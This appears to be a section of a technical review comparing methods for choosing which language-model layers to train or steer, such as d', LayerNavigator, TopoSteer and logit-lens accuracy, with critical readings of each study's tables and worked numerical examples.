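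The better hybrid also matches the best ordinary model under likelihood scoring, with 29.73% against 29.55% on C-Eval and 28.30% against 28.42% on CMMLU. Under written scoring it does much worse, with 20.19% against 29.40% on C-Eval and 20.80% against 28.25% on CMMLU. Replacing the shallow Qwen3 layers with a different kind of layer therefore made the model worse at writing an answer but not at ranking the four options. The similar likelihood scores could mean that training restored what the shallow layers contribute to ranking, or that both models are too close to chance for this scoring to show a difference.

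### A score for comparing boundaries

To check whether the rule depends on the midpoint, Wu and colleagues defined a boundary score from the same two measures. With $\mathrm{LS}$ for normalised sensitivity, $\mathrm{TP}$ for the normalised ratio and a bar for the average over a group of layers, it is

$$S(b) = \big(\overline{\mathrm{LS}}_{1:b} - \overline{\mathrm{LS}}_{b+1:L}\big) + \big(\overline{\mathrm{TP}}_{b+1:L} - \overline{\mathrm{TP}}_{1:b}\big)$$

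The score is high when the sensitive layers are in the shallow, trainable group and the layers with high ratios are in the deep, frozen group. Wu and colleagues computed it at a third, a half and two-thirds of depth. In a 28-layer model these fractions give 9.33, 14 and 18.67, which round to layers 9, 14 and 19:

| Split after layer | Share of layers trained | $S(b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 33% | 0.004 |
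| 14 | 50% | 0.138 |
| 19 | 66% | 0.392 |

Because all three scores are positive, they infer that the advice to train shallow layers holds at different boundaries. However, the score at layer 9 is almost zero, and a positive score only means that sensitivity is higher in the shallow group and the ratios are higher in the deep one. It doesn't show that a model trained with that boundary would perform better.

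Choosing the boundary by this score would select layer 19, the deepest candidate, and an even deeper layer might score higher. The formula tends to favour deeper boundaries whenever the ratios peak near the output, because it averages over each group regardless of its size. For example, in a four-layer model with sensitivities of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 and ratios of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, $S$ is 1.20 for a split after layer 1, 1.30 after layer 2 and 1.47 after layer 3. Freezing only the last layer scores best because its high ratio is no longer averaged with lower ones. The formula does not account for how many pretrained weights remain protected.

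Wu and colleagues trained models only with the midpoint split, so it is unknown whether a higher $S(b)$ leads to better results. Two more runs, with splits after layers 9 and 19, would have taken roughly nine days and shown whether test scores rise with $S(b)$.

Wang and colleagues applied their angle measurement to the same backbone, so three different procedures have now placed a boundary in Qwen3-0.6B:

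| Procedure | Last shallow layer | What researchers tested there |
|---|---|---|
| Bend in the angle curve | 11 | Repeating layers 12–14 |
| Midpoint | 14 | Training one half |
| Highest of the three $S(b)$ values | 19 | Nothing |

The results span eight layers, more than a quarter of the model. They are compatible, because a good place to start a repeated block may not be a good place to stop training. But none of them establishes a general border between shallow and deep layers that could be reused for other purposes.

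### Where a steering direction settles

A visible change might also indicate where to steer. *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) has data for checking this in seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Xu steered the models to explain things by analogy, using the average difference between activations on prompts that ask for an analogy and prompts that ask for a technical explanation. To find the best layer for steering each model, Xu tested every layer on 100 prompts and combined a judge model's ratings of the analogy, the fluency and how well the text answered the question.

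Xu also compared the steering vectors of neighbouring layers by cosine similarity. In early layers the direction changes quickly from one layer to the next. Later it settles, and neighbouring vectors become nearly parallel. Xu interprets the transition as the point where the model has finished computing the concept and starts to pass it on. The results were:

| Model | Layers | Base: best layer | Base: direction settles | Instruct: best layer | Instruct: direction settles |
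|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 2 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 5 | 26 | 18 | 28 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | 0 | 25 | 16 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 18 | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18 | 24 | 18 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 29 | 32 | 24 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 45 | 48 | 25 | 46 |

In all 14 models, the direction settles 3 to 25 layers after the best steering layer. The largest gap comes from a model that hardly responded to steering. The three Gemma base models had low scores at every layer, so their best layers of 2, 5 and 0 are close to arbitrary. Without them, the gap is 3 to 21 layers, with a median of 8.

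Xu writes that the best layers consistently fall near the transition, but a gap of eight layers is a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's depth. The problem is clearest in the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, where the direction settles at nearly the same depth, at layers 48 and 46, but the best layers for steering are 45 and 25. But steering improved the instruction-tuned version only modestly, so several of its layers may work almost equally well.

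An appendix to the paper does place the best layer for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B at the transition, at layer 29 instead of 18. That result comes from a different test, which counted words such as "imagine" in the output. The listed layers start at 28, so layer 18 could not have come out best. Layer 29 had the highest count, with three such words compared with two at layers 28, 30 and 31. For the main results, Xu relied on the sweep, not the transition.

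We can also check the fixed fractions against the table. The best layers of all seven instruction-tuned models lie between 25% and 80% of depth, the range that Siu and colleagues search. Five of the seven lie clearly below 50%, so a candidate list starting at the midpoint would miss them. The settling layer could at most set an upper limit for a sweep, which in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct would still leave more than 40 of the 64 layers to try.

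## Rules that choose a steering layer from activations

A layer sweep becomes impractical for steering several layers at once. A 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers, and each would need its own test. Several researchers have therefore proposed rules that score every layer and select the layer or layers with the highest scores, without testing any first. This usually takes little extra computation, because making a steering vector already requires running the model on pairs of texts, and each run yields activations at every layer. The curvature method of Azizi and colleagues still needs a small sweep, so it is not a rule of this kind.

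A good rule ranks the layers in the same order as a sweep, or at least puts one of the best layers first. It also has to beat choices that need no measurement, such as picking a random layer from the middle of the model.

### Separation along the steering direction

One group of rules assumes that steering works best where texts with the behaviour and texts without it lie far apart in the residual stream. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) measures this with the discriminability index $d'$. One projects each activation onto the line through the two groups' averages, so that each text becomes a single number, and then computes

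$$d' = \frac{|\mu^+ - \mu^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the groups' averages on the line, and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are their variances. If the averages are 3 apart and both groups have a standard deviation of 1.5, $d'$ is 2.

Separation should matter because a steering vector shifts every text's activations by the same amount in the same direction. This shift can move most texts from one group to the other if the groups are compact and far apart, but it is wrong for many texts if the groups overlap. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a later paper with nearly the same title, found that across 36 datasets, a higher $d'$ was associated with larger average effects and fewer texts that moved in the wrong direction.

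That result compares behaviours, but a rule for choosing a layer has to compare layers within one behaviour. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) allows this by computing separation and steerability for every combination of dataset and layer. It defines steerability as the slope of the line relating steering strength to the gap between the two answers' logits. The slope measures how much behaviour changes per unit of strength, but not damage to the text, so even a rule that predicted it perfectly might not find the layer with the highest $E_\varepsilon(l)$.

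*Predictable Steering* (Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports that $d'$ reliably identified the best layer for steering Gemma-2-9B-IT, the only model tested, on five sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour. For behaviours with a high $d'$, the position of the generated token's activation on the line also indicated whether steering had worked on a single question.

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) tested both uses in free-text generation. Choosing a layer by $d'$ still worked, although the result depended somewhat on which token supplied the training activations. Predicting success on single examples no longer worked. The paper suggests that part of the apparent link between activation geometry and steering may exist because multiple-choice questions are simple.

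LayerNavigator adds a second measurement to separation. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, designed it for steering several layers, and Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, give its formula. It first rescales every coordinate of the activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With $v$ as the steering vector at layer $l$ and $\delta_i$ as the difference between the two activations in pair $i$, the score is

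$$S_l = D_l + C_l, \qquad D_l = \frac{v^\top S_b\, v}{v^\top (S_b + S_w)\, v}, \qquad C_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\delta_i, v)$$

The matrix $S_b$ describes the scatter between the two groups' averages, and $S_w$ the scatter within the groups. $D_l$ is therefore the share of the total variation along $v$ that comes from the gap between the groups. The consistency $C_l$ measures how closely the individual pairs point in the direction of their average. Three pairs with cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would give a consistency of 0.6. The rule selects the $K$ layers with the highest sums for steering.

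The separability term is $d'$ in another form. For groups of equal size, the definitions give

$$D = \frac{d'^2}{d'^2 + 4}$$

so a $d'$ of 2 corresponds to a $D$ of 0.5, and a $d'$ of 6 to a $D$ of 0.9. On the same activations, the two rank layers identically. LayerNavigator can disagree with $d'$ only because of the rescaling and the consistency term. Consistency matters most among well-separated layers, where $D$ is close to its maximum of 1 and hardly varies.

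Both scores are computed on the same texts that produced the vector, which exaggerates the separation. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so even if its activations were pure noise, independent in every dimension, 100 texts per group would give a $d'$ of about $\sqrt{2 \times 2304/100} \approx 6.8$. The inflation is smaller in practice because real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions. Computing the scores on held-out pairs would remove the inflation.

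Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use separation as a filter instead of a ranking. They treat each layer's steering vector as a classifier, apply it to the examples it came from, and steer at every layer where its F1 score exceeds 0.7. With TP for correct detections, FP for false alarms and FN for misses, this score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

A vector that detects 80 of 100 texts with the behaviour and raises 30 false alarms scores 160/210, or 0.76, so its layer passes.

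The threshold is easy to reach. A classifier that labelled every text as showing the behaviour would score 0.67 if half the texts showed it and 0.82 if 70% did. The groups are likely to be unequal, because Vogels and colleagues sort prompts by whether the model shows the behaviour without steering.

Their full method also adjusts the strength at each token, using the largest $\alpha$ that keeps the stream within the range typical of the desired behaviour. Over six models, it had the best average rank of the four methods and settings compared, both on single-token answers and on free text. This is evidence for the filter and the adjustable strength together, and only one experiment isolates the filter. In that experiment, on five datasets in Gemma-2-2B, steering weakened once the threshold rose above about 0.8, which Vogels and colleagues attribute to steering being applied less often. Steering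 the same number of randomly chosen layers would show whether the filter picks better layers or only sets how many to use.

Other rules need more than the activations already computed for the steering vector. *REAL* trains a separate autoencoder for each layer or attention head, then ranks the layers or heads by how well their autoencoders' codes distinguish responses that show the behaviour from responses that violate it. *CogSteer* (2025) chooses a layer with a heuristic based on human eye movements.

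### Whether the lens can read the answer

The Linear Accessibility Profile measures how close a concept is to becoming an output token. Billa builds it on the logit lens. For $N$ prompts with known answers $t_i$, the main score is the lens's accuracy at layer $l$:

$$A_{\text{lin}}(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{top token of } \mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l^{(i)}) = t_i\big]$$

The rule is to steer at the layer with the highest accuracy. Finding that layer takes one run per prompt plus a multiplication by $W_U$ at each layer, which adds about 10% to the computation. Billa estimates that a full sweep of a 32-layer model takes about 30 times as much computation.

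The rule is based on treating the model's final readout as roughly linear. Under that approximation, adding a vector $v$ to the stream changes the logits by roughly the lens output for $v$ alone. Steering towards "Paris" should therefore work at layers where the lens output for the steering vector favours "Paris", and Billa argues that high accuracy identifies these layers.

Billa tested this on arithmetic, geography, sequences, word forms and analogies. To steer arithmetic towards "9", for example, Billa built a vector by contrasting prompts whose answer is 9 with the other prompts, then measured how much more likely the vector made "9" on those other prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers numbered from zero, lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering at layer 13, the middle of the model, had almost no effect on any of the five kinds of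 prompt.

A vector that pointed from London to Paris showed the same difference in generated text. Adding it at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while adding it at layer 13 did not change the text. A small network trained on the residual stream recovered 91% of the sequence answers at layer 5, so for these facts, a trained probe could read the answer many layers before steering took effect.

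Across a model's layers, the rank correlation between lens accuracy and the steering effect ranged from 0.63 to 0.92, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. But both tend to rise with depth, and any other measure that does so would also correlate with steering here. Over all 130 combinations of layer and prompt type in Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation was 0.78. The partial correlation controlling for depth was 0.51, so lens accuracy helps predict the steering effect beyond what depth alone predicts. For geography prompts alone, the partial correlation was 0.37 and not statistically significant.

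Billa also compared the chosen layers with the best ones from a full sweep of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the steering effect at each chosen layer as a share of the largest effect at any layer, worked out from the reported values. Billa left out the probe results for two families because they had too few prompts with the target answer:

| Prompts | Highest lens accuracy | Always layer 24 | Most accurate trained probe |
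|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Word forms | 99.6% | 99.6% | – |
| Analogies | 100% | 100% | – |
| Arithmetic | 100% | 92% | 87% |
| Geography | 100% | 79% | 40% |

The rule clearly beats choosing a layer with a trained probe, but it barely beats always steering at the second-to-last layer. Its perfect score on geography also depended on Billa excluding layer 25, the last layer, by hand because lens readings are anomalous there. Lens accuracy on geography was highest at that layer, but steering there achieved 0.1% of the best effect.

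The tuned lens was worse at choosing layers, even though it predicts the model's output better at every depth. Steering at the layer it chose achieved 8% of the best effect for analogies and slightly lowered the target's probability for arithmetic. Billa attributes this to the tuned lens measuring alignment with a different, trained map, while a steering vector passes through the model's own output projection.

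Another of Billa's measurements might make the exception for the last layer unnecessary. Billa added small random vectors at each layer and measured how strongly the logits changed. Layers where they changed a lot responded poorly to steering, and in three of the five families this sensitivity correlated with steering more strongly than lens accuracy did. For arithmetic, the correlation was −0.99, compared with 0.72 for the lens. The sensitivity fell from 583 at layer 23 to 415 at layer 24, then rose to 1,469 at layer 25, the last layer. Choosing the least sensitive layer would therefore have avoided it without a special rule, but would have picked layer 24 instead of the best layer, 23. The measurement also takes more compute than the lens because it uses ten random vectors per layer.

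Billa also tested whether lens accuracy predicts which concepts respond to steering at all. Across the mixed families, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant. Billa suspected that differences in format hid the relationship, and wrote 25 new families with uniform prompts and two possible answers each. Across the families that could be tested, the correlation was 0.86–0.91 in five models.

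Much of that correlation can come from families where both lens accuracy and the steering effect are near zero. Among families with a peak accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B, but stayed at 0.84–0.93 in the other three models. Lens accuracy also clearly fails to predict the steering effect for some families. For odd and even numbers in Gemma-2-2B, the lens reached 27% accuracy, but steering had almost no effect. When the lens was applied to the steering vector for this family, "odd" ranked below 13,000 other tokens.

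The biggest limit is that each prompt needs a single-token answer, and sycophancy has no such token. For refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Billa instead scored how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts, which is closer to $d'$ than to lens accuracy. Steering refusal already worked at layer 8 of 16.

A layer chosen for facts may therefore be a poor choice for a behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, lens accuracy peaked between layers 25 and 31, depending on the prompts, whereas in Raj's sweep of seven behaviours, the best layers were between 12 and 16. A vector's direct effect on the logits may be enough to favour a particular word, but not to change behaviour across many questions.

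### How much the examples differ

Nguyen and colleagues argue that separation and consistency both miss something about the pairs. Consistency compares only directions, so a pair whose two activations are far apart counts the same as a pair whose activations are close together. Their rule, TopoSteer, plots each pair's difference $\delta_i$ as a point, after the same rescaling as in LayerNavigator. It then finds the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight lines that connects all the points. The layer's score is the total length of those lines:

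$$s_l = \sum_{e\,\in\,\mathrm{MST}(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N)} \mathrm{length}(e)$$

With 700 pairs, the tree has 699 lines. The method requires computing the distance between every two points at every layer, but no further runs of the model. It steers the highest-scoring layers with the ordinary steering vector, computed from the unscaled activations.

Moving all the points by the same amount does not change the tree. The steering vector is the average of the differences, so it barely affects the score. Its only effect is through the rescaling, where a wider gap between the groups shortens the tree.

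The paper's main theorem describes what happens when the two groups' averages stay fixed and every text's distance from its group's average grows by a factor $k$. The tree's length grows in proportion to $k$, while LayerNavigator's separability falls. With $B$ for the variation between the groups along the steering vector and $W$ for the variation within them at $k = 1$, it is

$$D(k) = \frac{B}{B + k^2 W}$$

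Three pairs in a single dimension are enough to see both effects:

| $k$ | With the behaviour | Without it | Differences | Tree length | Separability $D$ | Consistency $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | −1.5, −2, −2.5 | 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5, 2, 3.5 | −0.5, −2, −3.5 | 1, 4, 7 | 6 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 5 | −0.5, 2, 4.5 | 0.5, −2, −4.5 | −1, 4, 9 | 10 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

In one dimension, the tree runs from the smallest difference to the largest. The average difference is 4 in every row, so all three rows have the same steering vector. For $k = 1$, each group has a variance of 1/6, which gives a separability of 16/(16 + 4/6), or 0.96. The theorem keeps the rescaling fixed. Rescaling each row separately would change the tree lengths to about 1.0, 2.6 and 3.5, but not their order.

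The theorem shows that the two rules can rank layers in opposite orders, but not which order is better for steering. In the last row, the first pair's difference is −1, so the steering vector points the wrong way for that pair. Separability and consistency both fall, as they should if steering becomes less reliable, but this row has the highest TopoSteer score.

The paper's motivation also seems to favour the opposite choice. Steering replaces many differences with their average, so Nguyen and colleagues ask how well one vector can represent them all. It represents them best when they are close together, which means a short tree. They acknowledge a version of this problem, in which the differences form two distant clusters. The line between the clusters then adds to the score, although the average lies in the gap and represents neither. Their method therefore reports what share of the tree's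 length comes from its longest line, but this doesn't change which layer it selects.

A wide spread might still mark good layers for another reason, for instance if it grows as the model computes how the behaviour applies to each question. In the Llama 8B model examined, the points were tightly clustered at layer 0 and spread out with depth, so a high score may partly indicate a later layer. Only steering experiments can show whether the score is useful.

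### The rules against a random middle layer

Nguyen and colleagues compared the rules on six sets of yes-or-no questions about traits such as conscientiousness. They used about 700 pairs to build the vectors and compute the scores, and 100 other questions for testing. The strength $\alpha$ was always 1. The random choice came from the middle third of the layers. The table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the trait, in percent, when steering one layer:

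| Model | Unsteered | Random | Separability $D$ only | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, directions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.73 | 70.46 | 72.79 | 73.79 | 72.79 | 72.79 |
| Llama 8B | 77.62 | 80.04 | 79.73 | 81.26 | 83.44 | 82.70 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.26 | 63.88 | 61.12 | 64.30 | 64.86 | 71.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.24 | 85.58 | 85.91 | 85.60 | 85.84 | 85.72 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.68 | 83.10 | 82.78 | 83.42 | 83.24 | 83.23 |

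On Qwen2.5-7B, the random layer did about as well as any rule, and no choice improved on the unsteered model by as much as one point. Gaps this small mean little, because reported scores can differ even when two rules pick the same layer. For conscientiousness in Qwen2.5-3B, ranking by separability alone and LayerNavigator both picked layer 21, but the paper reports 60.89% for one and 61.27% for the other.

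Choosing a layer by separability alone did worse than the random layer in three of the five models. Since $D$ and $d'$ rank layers alike apart from the rescaling, this is also evidence against relying on $d'$, although Hundia and colleagues showed that $d'$ successfully chose layers in a Gemma model.

The last column is a variant of TopoSteer that rescales every difference to length 1 before building the tree. The paper reports that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, which covered five models and one, two or three steered layers, but that count comes from the variant. TopoSteer as originally defined won seven comparisons, lost seven and tied one. The more successful version therefore discards the lengths of the differences, which is the information that Nguyen and colleagues say the other rules lack.

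The variant's advantage is largest in Qwen2.5-3B. For conscientiousness, steering three of its 36 layers (numbered from zero) gave these results:

| Choice | Layers | Answer showing the trait | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 69.41% | 5.06 |
| Random | 12, 13, 20 | 68.96% | 5.13 |
| LayerNavigator | 21–23 | 51.58% | 9.74 |
| TopoSteer | 21–23 | 51.58% | 9.74 |
| TopoSteer, directions only | 33–35 | 84.86% | 7.61 |

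With two possible answers, 50% means the model is indifferent between them, so steering at layers 21–23 almost erased its preference. It also nearly doubled the model's perplexity. Not steering at all would have been better than following either LayerNavigator or the original TopoSteer. The cause may be the strength of the steering rather than its location, since $\alpha$ was 1 at every layer, regardless of how long the vector was compared with the stream. Weaker steering at layers 21–23 might have worked.

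The variant also adapted very little to the trait. When limited to one layer of Qwen2.5-3B, it chose the last one, layer 35, for all six traits, so a fixed rule of steering the last layer would have given the same results without any measurement. The last layer was among the worst places to steer in the tests by Alvi and colleagues and by Billa, so its success here needs an explanation.

The vector may have corrected a general lean towards "Yes" or "No". A vector added to the last layer's output shifts the balance between the two answers by about the same amount on every question, because there are no later layers to adapt it. Suppose a model leans towards "No" and gives the conscientious answer a probability of 99% when that answer is "No" but 27% when it is "Yes", for an average of 63%. Raising the logit of "Yes" by 3 relative to "No" on every question changes these probabilities to 83%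 and 88%. The average rises to 86%, although the model has not become any more conscientious.

Nguyen and colleagues balanced the two answers in the pairs used to compute the vector, which should remove the most obvious source of such a shift. The explanation also applies fully only when layer 35 alone is steered, because layers 34 and 35 can still process a vector added at layer 33. Reporting results separately for questions where the trait calls for "Yes" and those where it calls for "No" would test the explanation.

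Nguyen and colleagues also searched through many other geometric scores, distance measures and numbers of layers, and picked the best combination for each model and trait after seeing the results. The chosen combinations matched or beat LayerNavigator in 29 of 30 cases, by 4 points on average, but no single score or distance was best in every case. The search shows that better layers exist, but it doesn't show that someone could have identified them beforehand. Selectors that learn to choose layers for each prompt, as in *Where to Steer* (2026) and *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026), need steered test runs for training. The selector in the second paper averaged 81.25% in the same tests, compared with 78.90% for TopoSteer.

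### The rules side by side

Apart from the F1 filter, which sets how many layers to steer, each rule ranks the layers and steers the highest:

| Rule | What it measures at each layer | Extra cost | Evidence for its choice of layer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d'$ | Gap between the groups divided by their spread, along the steering vector | Almost none | Found the best layer on five multiple-choice datasets in Gemma-2-9B-IT; also useful for free text | A close equivalent lost to random middle layers in three of five models |
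| LayerNavigator | Separability plus agreement between the pairs' directions | Almost none | Beat one random middle layer in all five models, by 0.02 to 3.3 points | Three layers it chose in Qwen2.5-3B were worse than no steering |
| In-Distribution Steering | F1 score of the steering vector as a classifier, with a threshold of 0.7 | Almost none | Only a test of different thresholds | Easy to pass; untested against random layers |
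| Linear Accessibility Profile | Share of prompts where the logit lens gives the right token | About 10% more computation per prompt | At least 99.6% of the best effect for five kinds of prompt in Gemma-2-2B | Single-token answers only; last layer excluded by hand |
| TopoSteer | Length of the tree connecting the pairs' differences | Distances between all pairs | Seven wins, seven losses and a tie against LayerNavigator | Highest where one vector represents the pairs worst |

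## Why no fully automatic rule is established

A rule is fully automatic if, given a new backbone and a task, it selects a layer or split point without steering trials, labelled outcomes or hand-chosen settings. It may use the text pairs that define the behaviour, since building a steering vector requires them. It may also contain constants if its developers fixed them once for every model.

In principle, $d'$, LayerNavigator and TopoSteer nearly qualify as fully automatic, because they rank layers using only the activations used to build the vector. Relying on such a ranking in an unfamiliar model requires four assumptions, each of which holds only in part: that a definite best place exists, that it depends on the backbone and not on the task or prompt, that it can be found from the unmodified model's activations, and that the rule needs no tuning.

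### Near ties between layers

The best layer for steering Llama-3.1-8B depends on the behaviour score, the kind of vector and how much damage is acceptable, just as a layer's importance depends on the test used to measure it. Even once these are set, several layers may do almost equally well.

*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* searched for the best layers to steer for individual yes-or-no questions about six traits, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, which both have 32 layers. Steering had an effect only in a narrow middle band of layers. The steering vectors for these layers pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya. The similarity reached 0.92 for neighbouring layers, so one could often replace the other. Repeating the search changed 3% of the layer choices because of tiny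 numerical differences, but it didn't change how well steering worked.

The right number of layers to steer can be as unclear as their position. The same study tried all 4,960 sets of three layers for each question. Where the model had room to improve, a third of the best sets in Llama and 61% in Aya included one of the first three layers. Steering these early layers did almost nothing, but the search had to return three layers. Compared with steering two layers, adding a third from the middle band gained 8.0 points in Llama and 7.3 in Aya, while adding one of the first three gained 0.02 and 0.15.

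When several layers perform almost equally well, it is hard to define the best one but easier to find a good one. A rule is useful if it lands anywhere in a good region, and most steering sweeps suggest that such a region exists. The evidence is weaker for split points. LayerTracer trained models at only one boundary, so nobody knows how wide the good region is or whether there is one.

### One layer for every prompt

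Within each model, Raj's best layers for different behaviours were at most four layers apart, which suggests that the best layer depends mostly on the model. But those layers were best on average over many questions. *Where to Steer* (April 2026) examined questions individually, using 13 sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about personality, moral views and risky AI behaviour. It steered Llama-2-7B-Chat (32 layers) and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat (40 layers) with mean-difference vectors.

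The study scored each layer on each prompt by its steerability, the slope of the line relating steering strength $\alpha$ to $m(\alpha)$, the log-probability lead of the answer that shows the behaviour. It used seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Since these average zero and their squares sum to 7, the slope is

$$s = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{\alpha} \alpha\, m(\alpha)$$

A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model the wrong way on that prompt.

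The baseline was the single layer with the highest average steerability for each behaviour, which for most behaviours was layer 11 or 13 in Llama and layer 21 or 31 in Qwen. Choosing the best layer for each prompt instead raised steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These layers were on average 3.8 layers away from the baseline layer in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen, and they included early, middle and late layers.

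The paper also proves that such differences are possible by constructing a tiny model in which two inputs receive the same two steering vectors. Without steering, each input has a behaviour score of 1. For the first input, steering at layer 1 raises the score to 3, while steering at layer 2 lowers it to 0. For the second, steering at layer 1 lowers the score to 0, while steering at layer 2 raises it to 6.

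The gains of 55% and 86% are upper limits. They come from choosing each layer after seeing its result on the same prompt, a choice that can never do worse than the fixed layer. Some of the differences may come from quirks of a prompt's wording that no rule could predict.

To find out how much is predictable, the researchers trained a small network for each behaviour. An existing text-embedding model from OpenAI turns the prompt into a list of 3,072 numbers, and the network uses these to predict the best layer. It learned from 400 prompts per behaviour, with another 100 for tuning and 500 for testing. The study also tried the network with Learn to Steer (L2S), a method that computes a different vector for each prompt. Average steerability on the test prompts, with the share of prompts that moved in the right direction in brackets, was:

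| Model and vector | Fixed layer | Predicted layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, mean difference | 1.259 (75.4%) | 1.502 (84.6%) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, L2S | 2.098 (89.9%) | 2.363 (91.8%) |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, mean difference | 1.493 (83.3%) | 1.675 (85.4%) |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, L2S | 1.888 (87.5%) | 2.071 (91.8%) |

With mean-difference vectors, the predictor gained 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen, far less than the upper limits. In Llama, changing the kind of vector helped more than changing the layer.

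The improvement persisted under several changes. With a sentence for or against the behaviour added to the prompt or the system message, the predictor still beat the fixed layer by 12–47% using mean-difference vectors, without retraining on such prompts. In Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, it raised average steerability from 0.229 to 0.985. On questions with longer answers about truthfulness and safety, it won seven of eight comparisons, but two of those wins list identical average scores for different models, probably because of a copying error.

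This predictor isn't an automatic rule, because it learns from a sweep. For each training prompt, the researchers steered every layer at six non-zero strengths and recorded which layer worked best. For 400 prompts in a 32-layer model, that makes 76,800 steered runs per behaviour, and someone must first decide which answer shows the behaviour so that the runs can be scored. The paper describes this as no extra work, since finding the best fixed layer takes the same sweep. That comparison is fair for methods that need a sweep, but a rule that didn't need one would avoid these runs.

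The differences between prompts do not seem to be only noise. In a study of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, steering a question at its own best layers worked better than steering it at the best layers of another question with the same right answer. This held for every trait in both models.

That study's method, W2S-Multi, extends the prompt-based predictor to several layers. The next table shows how far steering three layers raised the probability of the right answer, in percentage points, averaged over the six traits. It covers only questions where the model was less than 99% sure of the right answer beforehand:

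| How the three layers were chosen | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNavigator, same layers for every question | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| Highest average effect on the test questions, same layers for every question | 24.1 | 14.6 |
| W2S-Multi, predicted for each question | 30.3 | 15.1 |
| Best of all sets for each question, found by trial | 32.5 | 21.7 |

LayerNavigator made three of the six traits worse in Aya. The Aya averages are uncertain because they come from only 8 to 32 questions per trait, but the Llama results clearly favour choosing layers for each question.

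This evidence counts against rules that ignore the task, such as a fixed relative depth or a split point from $S(b)$ computed on prompts about opposites. An automatic rule that takes the prompt into account could still work. A fixed choice can also be good enough on average. In Llama, the best fixed layers in the table achieved about three-quarters of the gain from the best layers for each question, although finding them required knowing the correct answers to the test questions.

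### Reading the place from an unmodified model

Steering changes the residual stream, and its effect depends on how later layers respond to that change. An unsteered run doesn't include this response. Two layers could separate the same texts equally well, yet adding a vector at each could have different effects. A rule that uses only unsteered activations therefore relies on a correlation between how well a layer separates texts and how the model responds to steering there, and researchers have to check that correlation in each new model.

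The best evidence that steering often works well at the layer with the highest $d'$ comes from *Sweep Less, Steer More*. It compared steering at that layer with a full sweep of 22 layers and five strengths, for five behaviours in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. On multiple-choice questions, the layer with the highest $d'$ achieved a median of 83% of the sweep's improvement, with 5 steered settings instead of 110. Trying the top three layers achieved 97% with 15 settings. On free-text answers, the top three achieved 90–100%, depending on which tokens the activations came from.

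The median does not show that some choices were poor. For hallucination in Llama, the highest-ranked layer raised accuracy from 36% to 48%, while the best layer in the sweep reached 80%. For sycophancy in Llama, the highest-ranked layer lowered accuracy from 86% to 82%, a difference of only two questions because each test had 50.

These results look much better than those of Nguyen and colleagues, who found that ranking layers by separability alone did worse than picking a random middle layer in three of five models. One likely reason is that they always steered at a strength of 1. The newer study used labelled validation questions to set the strength at each layer, which can make steering work at layers where the standard strength is too weak or too strong. It also used these questions to choose among the top three layers.

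The candidate range, layers 10 to 31 for all three models, also came from earlier research and not from the rule. It ends at Llama's last layer but leaves out the last ten of Gemma's 42 layers. So $d'$ can greatly reduce the work in a sweep, but someone still has to choose the range of layers and score the steered answers.

Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested whether LayerNavigator chooses the same layers when the questions used to build the steering vectors are reworded. They covered six traits and five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. To reword the questions, they used three programs that try to preserve the meaning. One replaces words with synonyms, one changes characters as a typo would, and one uses another language model to fill in replacement words.

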